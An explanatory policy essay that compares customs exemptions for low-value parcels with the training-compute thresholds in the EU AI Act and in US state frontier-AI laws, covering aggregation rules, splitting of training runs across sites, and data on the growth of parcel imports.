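# Customs exemptions for low-value parcels and compute thresholds in AI law: volume growth, splitting and erosion

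## Exemptions for small quantities in customs and AI law

A de minimis exemption frees imports below a set value from duty and most paperwork. The United States had one from 1938 to 2025, and the European Union had its own. Both withdrew them after online shopping increased small parcels from occasional shipments to billions a year. AI laws create a similar exemption with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which extra obligations apply. A developer whose model needed less avoids the heaviest of these obligations. The EU's AI Act and the frontier model law that California adopted in 2025 both set such a threshold.

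Compute thresholds might fail in the way the parcel exemptions did if developers spread training over many sites, if they split one model's development into legally separate parts, or if capable models come to need less computation. The comparison depends on premises, any of which could be false.

### Why states let small parcels in free

Customs duty is a tax on goods that cross a border, usually a percentage of their value. Officers rarely know what the goods cost, so they start from the declared value, which the sender or importer writes on the paperwork. At a duty rate of 20 percent, the duty on shoes with a declared value of $50 is $10. To collect it, somebody has to classify the shoes, check the declared value, issue a bill and take the payment. That work is not much greater for a shipment worth $50,000, so below some value, collecting the duty costs the state more than the duty brings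 in.

The Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025) traces the US exemption to local customs officers who waived small duties on their own judgment. Congress made the practice legal in 1938, with a limit of $1 for ordinary imports. Ten years later, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed the customs service for the Treasury and estimated that handling one mailed package cost $1.59. By then, a New York post office was letting in packages worth up to about $5, without authority, if the duty was less than about $1. Collecting $1 in duty on such a package would have lost the government 59 cents. In 1953 Chapman Rose, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, described the waste to Congress as "spending a dollar to collect 50 cents".

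Most other advanced economies have had some version of the rule, as Brookings' *Small parcels, big problems* notes, and its original purpose was to save customs services work. The purpose later changed in the United States, where Congress cited benefits to businesses and consumers when it raised the limit from $200 to $800 in 2015. The cost of collection could hardly have justified the new limit, since even a 10 percent duty on an $800 parcel would be $80.

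### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

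This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. In practice it would take longer, because chips in training typically reach only 20 to 60 percent of their top speed.

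Developers can estimate the total without watching any chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

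6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula leaves out a small part of the computation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the EU threshold, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only those active parameters.

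The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method if, in the developer's best judgment, the result is within 30 percent of the true value.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but a developer learns this only by building and testing it. By contrast, anyone who knows the planned size of the model and its training data can calculate the training compute before training starts. The AI Act relies on this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, says that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate compute in advance. They must therefore notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Erben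 and colleagues think a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins.

Compute has also tracked capability. A model's prediction error falls along fairly smooth curves, called scaling laws, as training compute rises, and a plot of 231 language models in the study by Erben and colleagues has this shape. The link is looser for practical skills, where compute gives some guide to average performance over many tasks but an unreliable one to performance on any single task. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, likewise settled on compute as a reasonable proxy when it set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the export of certain models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence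 Diffusion Framework*.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run at around $100 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Outsiders can also check, at least in principle, how much compute a run used, because a cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, even without seeing the model.

Heim and Koessler add that compute thresholds are hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold ends up with a weaker model, which is the kind lawmakers meant to exempt. A shipper who splits a $2,000 consignment into three parcels loses only the extra postage. If Heim and Koessler are right, the two exemptions differ greatly in this respect, though their argument depends heavily on the design and training method staying the same.

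The two exemptions also save different people work. The customs exemption was originally meant to save the government work. A compute threshold saves work for developers of models below it, and lets a regulator with a small staff concentrate on a few models. Models above the threshold are still allowed, but in the EU their developers must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Developers of models below the threshold may still have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

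### The four parts of an exemption

Any exemption for small quantities needs a measure, a limit, a unit of count and an aggregation rule. The unit of count is what the limit applies to. The aggregation rule combines several small units before their total is compared with the limit.

| Part | Customs example: the former US exemption | AI example: the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Retail value of the goods in the country they ship from | Training compute in FLOP |
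| Level | $800 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Unit of count | Everything one person imports in one day | One model |
| Aggregation rule | An order sent in separate lots to gain the exemption loses it | Later fine-tuning before release adds to the first run's total |

Public debate tends to focus on where the threshold is set, and thresholds vary. The EU's customs limit was €150, which dates from 2009 according to *The increasing share of low-value transactions in international trade* (2024). California's AI law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

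The less visible parts of the exemption matter as much. Suppose a shopper orders $2,000 worth of shoes and the seller sends them in four $500 boxes. If the law applied the limit to each box, all four would enter duty-free. Adding up a person's imports for each day catches the split if the boxes arrive together, but not if they arrive on four different days. The rule about separate lots covers both cases, provided that the customs officer who has one box can find out about the other three.

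The same problem arises with AI models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then fine-tunes it (trains it further on selected material) with another 3 × 10²⁴. Neither stage reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they total 1.1 × 10²⁵. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's law also adds the stages together, including any later reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Commission's guidelines also count compute used to generate training data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible.

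A customs officer can use a parcel's declared value, if honest, to calculate the duty owed, but can infer very little from it about whether the parcel contains narcotics or goods made with forced labour. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, complained in 2024 of a "false premise that low value means low risk". Compute, by contrast, is always a proxy, because regulators are not concerned with the amount of computation itself.

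Both systems let officials apply the rules to cases below the threshold. The US Treasury could make exceptions to the customs exemption to protect revenue or stop unlawful imports. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### Three ways an exemption can erode

An exemption can erode while its wording stays the same, for example when more units qualify for it. In 1951 the US Tariff Commission warned that free entry could, without controls, feed a large mail-order business in articles of small value. That business arrived with online retail. According to S&P Global (2025), the rise in the threshold to $800 encouraged companies to ship cheap goods in a separate package for each order. Entries under the exemption grew from 153 million in 2015 to more than a billion in 2023.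 This growth doesn't require importers to evade the rule. A $20 shirt is a small import, and the trouble comes from the number of shirts. The counterpart in AI would be a growing number of models below the compute threshold, each of them minor on its own.

Splitting, by contrast, starts with a large quantity and divides it into parts small enough to be exempt. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the economist Anne Krueger on warehouses in northern Mexico that repackage Chinese goods into parcels worth less than $800 each and send them across the border, a practice known as the "Tijuana two-step". For AI, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for when a developer divides a training run into smaller workloads and runs them in parallel with different cloud companies, so that no single company sees a reportable amount.

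An exemption also erodes when the items below the threshold come to matter more, even if they grow neither larger nor more numerous. In customs, this happens whenever a government raises its tariffs. Exempting an $800 parcel costs the treasury $40 at a 5 percent duty and $240 at 30 percent. In AI, it happens as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that a given amount of training compute yields more capability. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP can then do more than its predecessors could. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress, not circumvention. That fairly describes developers' motives, but the regulator misses the same models either way.

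These problems need different remedies. Adding up the pieces helps against splitting, but not against a large volume of genuinely low-value parcels or a small model that has become more capable.

### Avoidance, evasion and the comparison with banks

Avoidance means lawfully staying below a limit, while evasion means concealing that one has passed it. Under the former US exemption, a shopper who ordered $700 worth of goods one week and another $700 worth the next was avoiding duty. A seller who wrote $700 on the invoice for goods worth $1,200 was evading it by undervaluation. A developer who stops training a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay below the AI Act's threshold is avoiding the Act's heavier obligations.

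Whether splitting is avoidance or evasion depends on what the threshold applies to. The AI Act applies its compute threshold to the model, so if a developer splits one training run among ten cloud companies, the shares still count toward one total, and a developer who does not disclose that total is evading the law. The same split might be legal under a rule that applied the threshold separately to the amount each cloud company supplied.

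Published work on split training runs usually compares them with split bank deposits. Banks must report large cash transactions, and splitting a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report is called "structuring". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) applied the word to compute-heavy projects that a developer might split into sub-projects below a reporting threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) drew the same parallel with money laundering. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared identity checks on buyers of compute to those in finance, and noted that a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over several others.

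Searches of preprints and the wider web found no earlier comparison between compute thresholds and customs exemptions for parcels, so the one made here appears to be new. The banking comparison fits evasion well, because the depositor has something to hide and the natural remedy is for banks, or cloud companies, to share what they know. It is less useful for understanding lawful growth, and a great many of the parcels that overwhelmed the customs exemptions were accurately labelled.

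## What the law counts: parcel, buyer, model or developer

Whether splitting works depends on what the law counts. The US and EU customs exemptions used different units, and AI laws use two others, the model and the developer.

### The United States counted a buyer's day

The US exemption is in section 1321 of title 19 of the U.S. Code (2018). Congress authorised the Secretary of the Treasury to admit goods free of duty if the total retail value of the exempt goods "imported by one person on one day" stayed within a limit. The Secretary set that limit by regulation and could not set it below $800. Separate limits applied to gifts (at least $100) and goods in travellers' luggage (at least $200).

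The retail value is the value in the country the goods ship from, a measure Congress adopted in 1965. A shirt that sells for $12 in a Chinese shop and $30 in an American one counts as $12, so a buyer could import 66 of these shirts in a day free of duty. If the American price counted, the buyer could import only 26.

The unit dates back to the original exemption of 1938, according to the rule that suspended the exemption for most parcels (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2026). Congress raised the limit from $1 to $5 in 1978, to $200 in 1993 and later to $800, but never changed the unit. Since there was no monthly or yearly limit, a buyer who used the full exemption every day could import $365 worth of goods a year under the original limit and $292,000 under the last one.

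Section 1321's rule on separate lots depends on whether the seller divided "a single order or contract" to gain the exemption. The regulation implementing the statute, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Importations not over $800*, left this judgment to the port director, the customs official in charge of a port. The port director had to let a shipment worth up to $800 in free unless there was reason to believe both that it was one of several lots from one order and that someone had sent it separately for the "express purpose" of getting free entry or avoiding another law.

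Calculating the daily total takes only addition, but the rule on separate lots depends on the sender's motive. The port director could work from an oral declaration, a cargo manifest or a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods). A bill of lading for one parcel doesn't show whether another will arrive next week.

### A $2,400 order in three parcels

Suppose a shopper in Ohio orders $2,400 worth of shoes from a foreign seller, who sends them in three $800 parcels. Each parcel on its own is just within the limit. The duty rate is 10 percent, or $80 per parcel.

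If all three arrive on the same day, the day's imports are worth three times the limit. Read literally, the statute limits the value of the goods exempted, so one parcel could still enter free and the shopper would owe $160 on the other two. But if the seller split the order to gain the exemption, none of the three parcels is exempt and the shopper owes $240.

If the parcels arrive on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each day's total is $800 and the daily limit has no effect. The shopper still owes $240 if the seller staggered the parcels to avoid duty. But if the seller split the order for another reason, such as three factories finishing the shoes at different times, the shopper owes nothing.

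| How the shoes arrive | Duty if the seller split the order to gain the exemption | Duty if the seller had another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three parcels on one day | $240 | $160 |
| Three parcels on three days | $240 | $0 |

To collect the $240 in the three-day case, an officer would have to link the parcels to one order and have grounds to suspect the seller's motive. Customs had no automatic check for even the simpler daily total for years, and it planned to begin automated warnings only in January 2025, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Delay in ACE Automation of De Minimis $800 Threshold*.

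Congress added a penalty in July 2025, shortly before the exemption ended. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Administrative exemptions*, anyone who uses the exemption to bring in goods that violate another customs law faces a civil fine, capped at $5,000 the first time and at $10,000 for any repeat.

### The European Union counted the consignment

Until 30 June 2026, goods from outside the EU were exempt from customs duty if their consignment had an intrinsic value of €150 or less, according to the European Commission's *EU applies €3 customs duty per item on low-value e-commerce consignments*. Intrinsic value is the price of the goods without transport or insurance. The exemption did not cover alcohol, perfume or tobacco.

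The EU limit was much lower than the American one, but it did not cap how much a buyer could import duty-free in a day. A shopper who received three €150 consignments on the same morning owed no customs duty on any of them if customs accepted them as separate.

But the EU's unit was easier to check. An EU officer needed only the consignment and an honest invoice to apply the limit, while an American officer also needed to know what else the same person had imported that day.

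The EU's temporary replacement, a duty of €3 per item, uses an even smaller unit. An item is one or more goods in a consignment that share a tariff classification, a description and, where relevant, an origin. This gives sellers a reason to combine sales instead of splitting them. If 50 customers each buy a €2 phone case, the duty is €150 if the seller sends 50 consignments, but €3 if the seller declares them as one consignment of identical goods. Customs officers who detect such a grouping must therefore treat the sales separately and charge the duty on each.

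### The EU's AI Act counts a model's whole training

Article 51(2) of the AI Act, as quoted by Erben and colleagues, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. "Cumulative" means that all the computation used to train a model is counted together, however many stages, machines or buildings the developer used.

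A model also has to be general-purpose. As a guide, the European Commission uses a lower compute figure of 10²³ FLOP, the amount typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The model must also be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets both criteria, but the Commission would exclude it if it can do little else. In exceptional cases, a model below 10²³ FLOP can count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

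Someone then has to decide which computation counts toward the total. Erben and colleagues recommended including everything that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and allowing exceptions only under clear criteria. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines use much the same test, so the total includes computation for pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), later training stages and generating synthetic data.

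Including everything by default is useful because developers keep changing how they train, so a fixed list of stages would soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues describe models that learn from other models' output or by playing against themselves, and companies that update their models so often that a new model is hard to tell from a modified one. But the test excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, however much this improves the answers, because answering does not change the parameters.

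A large model's training compute also counts toward a smaller or cheaper version that a developer makes from it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). However, such derived models are among the hard cases in deciding what counts as one model.

These details have less legal force than the threshold. The word "cumulative" is in the Act, but the guidelines on what it includes are only the European Commission's interpretation. The Commission acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. A developer whose total depends on a disputed item, such as data generation, could take the question to court.

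The compute threshold is also a presumption that a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that it does not. By contrast, an American shopper could not have obtained the customs exemption for a $900 parcel by arguing that the contents were harmless.

### California counts the model, then the developer's revenue

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, notes that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most advanced AI models. The first was California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes operations used in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results).

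California's total can differ from the EU's for the same project. Read literally, the AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer who moved part of a training run to integer (whole-number) arithmetic would lower the EU total but not the Californian one.

Synthetic data can have the opposite effect, because SB 53's list of what counts toward the total does not mention it. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate data and 9 × 10²⁵ to train a model on it, the European Commission would normally count 1.1 × 10²⁶. Read literally, SB 53 might count only 9 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold. A California court could still decide that generating the data was part of training.

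The law applies from the start of a training run. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and it counts the compute the person intends to use. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore a frontier developer on the first day of training, when it has performed almost none of them.

California then applies a second limit, based on the company's revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same owner. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue is therefore large if its parent company earned another $400 million. SB 53 does not add together affiliates' compute in the same way, which could matter if sister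 companies share the work on one model.

All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and must notify the state of serious safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Because developers count as large only above a revenue limit, a new company that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and still be exempt from these additional duties.

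California's lawmakers accepted some risk to spare smaller firms. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, amendments had raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate an individual model below the EU threshold.

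### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, along with models distilled from them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Distillation means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

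The original act also added up spending across a developer's models. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, a "large developer" was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, and a distilled model counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. A company that had distilled 15 models at $7 million each would have been a large developer, with $105 million in spending. None of the current state laws adds up compute across models in this way.

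A limit in dollars has its own weakness, because the price of computation changes. If that price halved, a training run that used to cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall outside the original act, despite using the same number of operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). It removed the cost test and the provision on distilled models, leaving a definition of a frontier model that Cooley calls nearly identical to California's. It also replaced the $100 million spending test for large developers with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

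Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue limits in July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on the same date as New York's, and many of its main duties begin in 2028. From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must also pay for an annual independent audit.

Two newer laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 has no such definition. If ten companies split the training of one model under a common plan, New York and Illinois could treat the group as a single developer. No court has yet decided how much coordination this requires.

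| Law | Measure | Level | Unit of count | Aggregation rule | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former US customs exemption | Retail value in the country of shipment | $800 | One person's imports in one day | Daily total; an order split to gain the exemption loses it | Carrier or other party that enters the goods |
| Former EU customs exemption | Intrinsic value | €150 | Consignment | Goods in the same consignment | Party that files the customs declaration |
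| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations | More than 10²⁵ | Model | All training, including fine-tuning and, in the Commission's view, synthetic data | Developer, to the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations; revenue | More than 10²⁶; more than $500 million for heavier duties | Model; then developer with affiliates | First run plus later modifications; affiliates' revenue | Developer, in a public report at release |
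| New York and Illinois acts | As in California | As in California | As in California, but a developer can be a group acting in concert | As in California | As in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement |

### Who has to report the total

In both customs and AI law, the figure that decides whether the exemption applies comes from someone who may benefit if it is low. The importer or seller supplies the value of the goods, and the developer estimates the training compute. Customs officers can open a parcel at the border and compare the goods with the declaration. Training runs have no equivalent point of inspection, so if a developer doesn't report a run, officials may not know there is anything to inspect.

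The EU's rules give officials more information about a model's training compute than California's do. A developer's notice to the European Commission must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The basic report that SB 53 requires includes details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. Readers can tell from the report that the developer considers the model to be above the threshold, but not by how much. A developer that considers its model to be below the threshold does not have to publish the report.

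New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every two years with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Ownership records would help officials find affiliates whose revenue counts. The list does not include training compute, but the state office in charge can ask for more information.

Employees are another source of information. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a violation of the law to the Attorney General or federal authorities. This could help expose a hidden training run, because some of the people who worked on it would know the total compute or could calculate it from the size of the model and its training data.

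### One training run in ten data centres

If a developer trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and divides the work equally among ten data centres, each centre performs 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 10,300 Nvidia A100 chips 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed.

The EU's threshold applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If it applied to each data centre, none of the ten would exceed it. Because it applies to the model, the developer has to add the shares:

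10 × 10²⁵ FLOP = 10²⁶ FLOP

The model is therefore at ten times the EU threshold, just as it would be if the developer had trained it in one building. If a run of C operations is spread equally over n sites, each site performs C/n operations and the total is still C.

The developer gets the same answer from the formula based on the model's design, which does not include the number of sites. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

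When a limit applies to each parcel, splitting an order into more parcels lowers the value that customs compares with the limit. Training a model across more data centres lowers the share of the work done at each site, but the AI Act's threshold does not apply to that share.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the example's run of exactly 10²⁶ is not enough. If the developer then fine-tunes the model with 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the original run, the total rises to 1.001 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The use of ten data centres again makes no difference, because one developer used all of their compute to train one model.

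Developers would also gain little by moving the sites to other states. New York's act applies to frontier models that developers train, release or operate "in whole or in part" in the state. Using one data centre in New York would bring a model under the act, as would releasing it there after training it in ten other states.

The developer does gain secrecy, because each data centre's operator sees no more than 10²⁵ FLOP and an investigator would have to combine ten sets of records to find the total. But the developer knows the total and still has to report it to the European Commission. The developer could lawfully avoid the threshold only by using less compute, or by showing that the work produced more than one model or belonged to more than one developer.

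## How parcels outgrew the exemptions

The number of exempt parcels could have grown because shoppers lawfully ordered more cheap goods from abroad, because sellers split larger orders, or because sellers declared false values. The cause matters for the comparison with AI because aggregation rules and inspections don't address lawful growth. In the United States, most of the growth appears to have been lawful. There is less evidence about the EU.

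### The growth in numbers

*The Value of De Minimis Imports* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2024) compiles the official US statistics up to 2023, some of them obtained through a freedom of information request. U.S. Customs and Border Protection has since reported a total of more than 1.36 billion shipments for fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Each entry in the table is one shipment that claimed the exemption.

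| Year | Entries (millions) | Official value ($ billions) | Average value per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 110.5 | 0.05 | $0.45 |
| 2015 | 138.9 | 1.6 | $12 |
| 2016 | 224.0 | 9.2 | $41 |
| 2017 | 332.3 | 13.0 | $39 |
| 2018 | 410.6 | 29.2 | $71 |
| 2019 | 503.1 | 56.2 | $112 |
| 2020 | 636.7 | 67.0 | $105 |
| 2021 | 771.5 | 43.5 | $56 |
| 2022 | 685.4 | 46.5 | $68 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 54.5 | $54 |
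| 2024 | 1,360 | – | – |

The 2024 total works out to about 3.7 million parcels a day. In 2023, customs processed 39.1 million formal entries, the full declarations required for shipments worth more than $2,500, so exempt parcels outnumbered them by about 26 to one. Exempt parcels made up a far smaller share of trade by value, because one formal entry can cover a container with thousands of items. In 2023, they accounted for 7.3 percent of US imports of consumer goods other than food and cars.

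The counts are fairly consistent across sources, although the Congressional Research Service gives 153 million for 2015 instead of 139 million. The values are much less reliable. An average of 45 cents per parcel in 2012 is hard to believe, and the early totals probably leave out most of the goods. The average rose to $112 in 2019 and halved by 2021. Changes in shopping are unlikely to explain all of that swing.

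The values are unreliable partly because nobody needed them to calculate a duty. The US Census Bureau leaves exempt parcels out of its trade statistics, and many of these parcels entered on a carrier's cargo list without a tariff code. Any undervaluation also lowers the official total.

Other estimates depend on which parcels they cover. The three express carriers that gave Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal their records handled 15 percent of exempt parcels in 2021 but 36 percent of the value. Their average parcel was worth about $134, while the official figures imply an average of about $42 for all other exempt parcels. Applying the express carriers' average to all exempt parcels would therefore greatly overstate the total value.

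The EU recorded 2.3 billion shipments below its €150 limit in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, according to figures that Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal cite. In Spain, low-value shipments grew from around 10 percent of import transactions in the early 2000s to more than half.

### How much the higher limit mattered

The US limit rose from $200 to $800 in March 2016. Adjusting the $200 limit for inflation would have raised it to about $328, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected the change to cost the government $153 million over ten years.

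The timing suggests that the higher limit encouraged growth. Entries rose by 26 percent in the three years before 2015, then more than doubled between 2015 and 2017, before the United States imposed its large tariffs on Chinese goods.

But most of the later parcels would have qualified under the old limit too. The average exempt parcel in fiscal 2023 was worth $54. If more than 27 percent of parcels had been worth over $200, those parcels alone would have pushed the average above $54:

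0.27 × $200 = $54

So at least 73 percent of the 2023 parcels, or about 730 million, were worth $200 or less. The total for all parcels in 2015 was 139 million, which means parcels within the old $200 limit grew by at least 591 million, more than two-thirds of the increase. This calculation relies on declared values, and some buyers may have needed the higher daily limit because several cheap parcels arrived together. Even so, the higher limit can directly explain only a minority of the growth.

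The number of exempt parcels can grow quickly even when the limit does not change. In the EU, the limit stayed at €150 while the number more than doubled in a single year.

### From containers to single parcels

A foreign seller can reach American shoppers in two ways. In the older way, the seller or a retailer imports goods in bulk, pays duty on them and sells them from an American warehouse. In direct-to-consumer shipping, the seller sends each order from abroad straight to the buyer.

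Suppose a seller had $100,000 worth of shirts and 5,000 customers who each wanted $20 worth. If the seller imported all the shirts in one container at a duty rate of 15 percent, the duty would have been $15,000. If the seller sent each customer a separate parcel, the duty under the exemption would have been zero. Each buyer would have imported only $20 worth, which was within the daily limit, and US law did not limit the total one company could sell this way.

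Flying 5,000 parcels directly to buyers costs more than shipping one container. The exemption made up for this by removing the duty, as well as paperwork that would otherwise have cost far more per parcel than per shirt in a container.

Shein, a clothing retailer founded in China, and Temu, an online marketplace for cheap goods, built very large businesses this way. A congressional committee estimated that the two companies accounted for 30 percent of exempt US imports. By January 2024, Temu had 51 million active users and Shein 26 million, compared with Amazon's 67 million. Sellers on Amazon mostly import in bulk to American warehouses, according to Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal.

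Tariffs made direct shipping more attractive, because those that the United States imposed on Chinese goods from 2018 in trade disputes did not apply to parcels that qualified for the exemption. In the product groups that consumers usually order, the typical US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 4.0 percent before March 2016 to 15.3 percent afterwards, while the rate for other countries fell slightly. Sending $100,000 worth of Chinese goods as exempt parcels therefore saved $15,300 in duty, up from $4,000.

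The Cato Institute attributes the sharp growth in exempt parcels to this trade war. It argues that Chinese suppliers used to ship cheap clothing and accessories in bulk, and that the new duties pushed them toward single parcels. That incentive was real, but the figures do not support it as the only cause, because the count had already more than doubled before the 2018 tariffs.

Parcels from other countries also grew quickly. China's share of exempt parcels fell from about three in four in 2018 to 62 percent in 2021, according to *Destroying De Minimis*, a defence of the exemption by the think tank American Action Forum. Applied to the official totals, these shares imply that parcels from China increased from about 308 million to 478 million, while parcels from everywhere else increased faster, from about 103 million to 293 million. Some of the parcels from elsewhere probably contained Chinese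 goods sent through warehouses in Mexico or Canada, but those two countries together supplied only 11 percent of the total.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection also attributes the growth to the pandemic and to its own test of a simpler electronic filing, Entry Type 86, which it started in 2019 to get better data. Filers had to supply a tariff code, and in return they could use the exemption for goods that other agencies regulate, such as some foods and cosmetics. These filings grew from 122 million in 2020 to 623 million in 2023. The test did not cause all of that growth, because some of the parcels would have entered anyway on a carrier's cargo list, but it did make shipping large numbers of small parcels easier.

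### Splitting and the $800 daily limit

Splitting can explain only a small part of the increase. A seller who divides an order worth more than $800 into the fewest parcels that fit under the limit gets parcels that average more than $400. An order worth $900, for example, becomes two parcels averaging $450. If more than 13.5 percent of all parcels had come from such splits, the overall average would have been above $54. The real share was probably much smaller, because most of the other parcels were worth something too.

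The daily limit of $800 was also far too high to affect most shoppers. The average parcel was worth $54, so a buyer could have received 14 every day and stayed below the limit, and a seller had no reason to split an order of that size to avoid duty. American Action Forum estimates that each household actually received about eight parcels a year.

There was an incentive to split larger orders, and little chance of being caught. In 1937 the Treasury's general counsel told Congress that customs collectors kept card indexes to help them decide whom to exempt. If a traveller crossed the Canadian border every day with small amounts of goods to sell, the collector could recognise the pattern and charge duty. This worked because the same officer might see the same traveller many times.

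A card index is little use for tracking parcels that arrive by different routes. In 1951 a member of Congress asked Philip Nichols, a Treasury lawyer, how often one person could use the exemption. Nichols replied that the bill set no limit for mail, and added, "You could not enforce such a provision if there were one." The Congressional Research Service notes that, despite this warning, Congress adopted the rule against sending an order in separate lots two years later.

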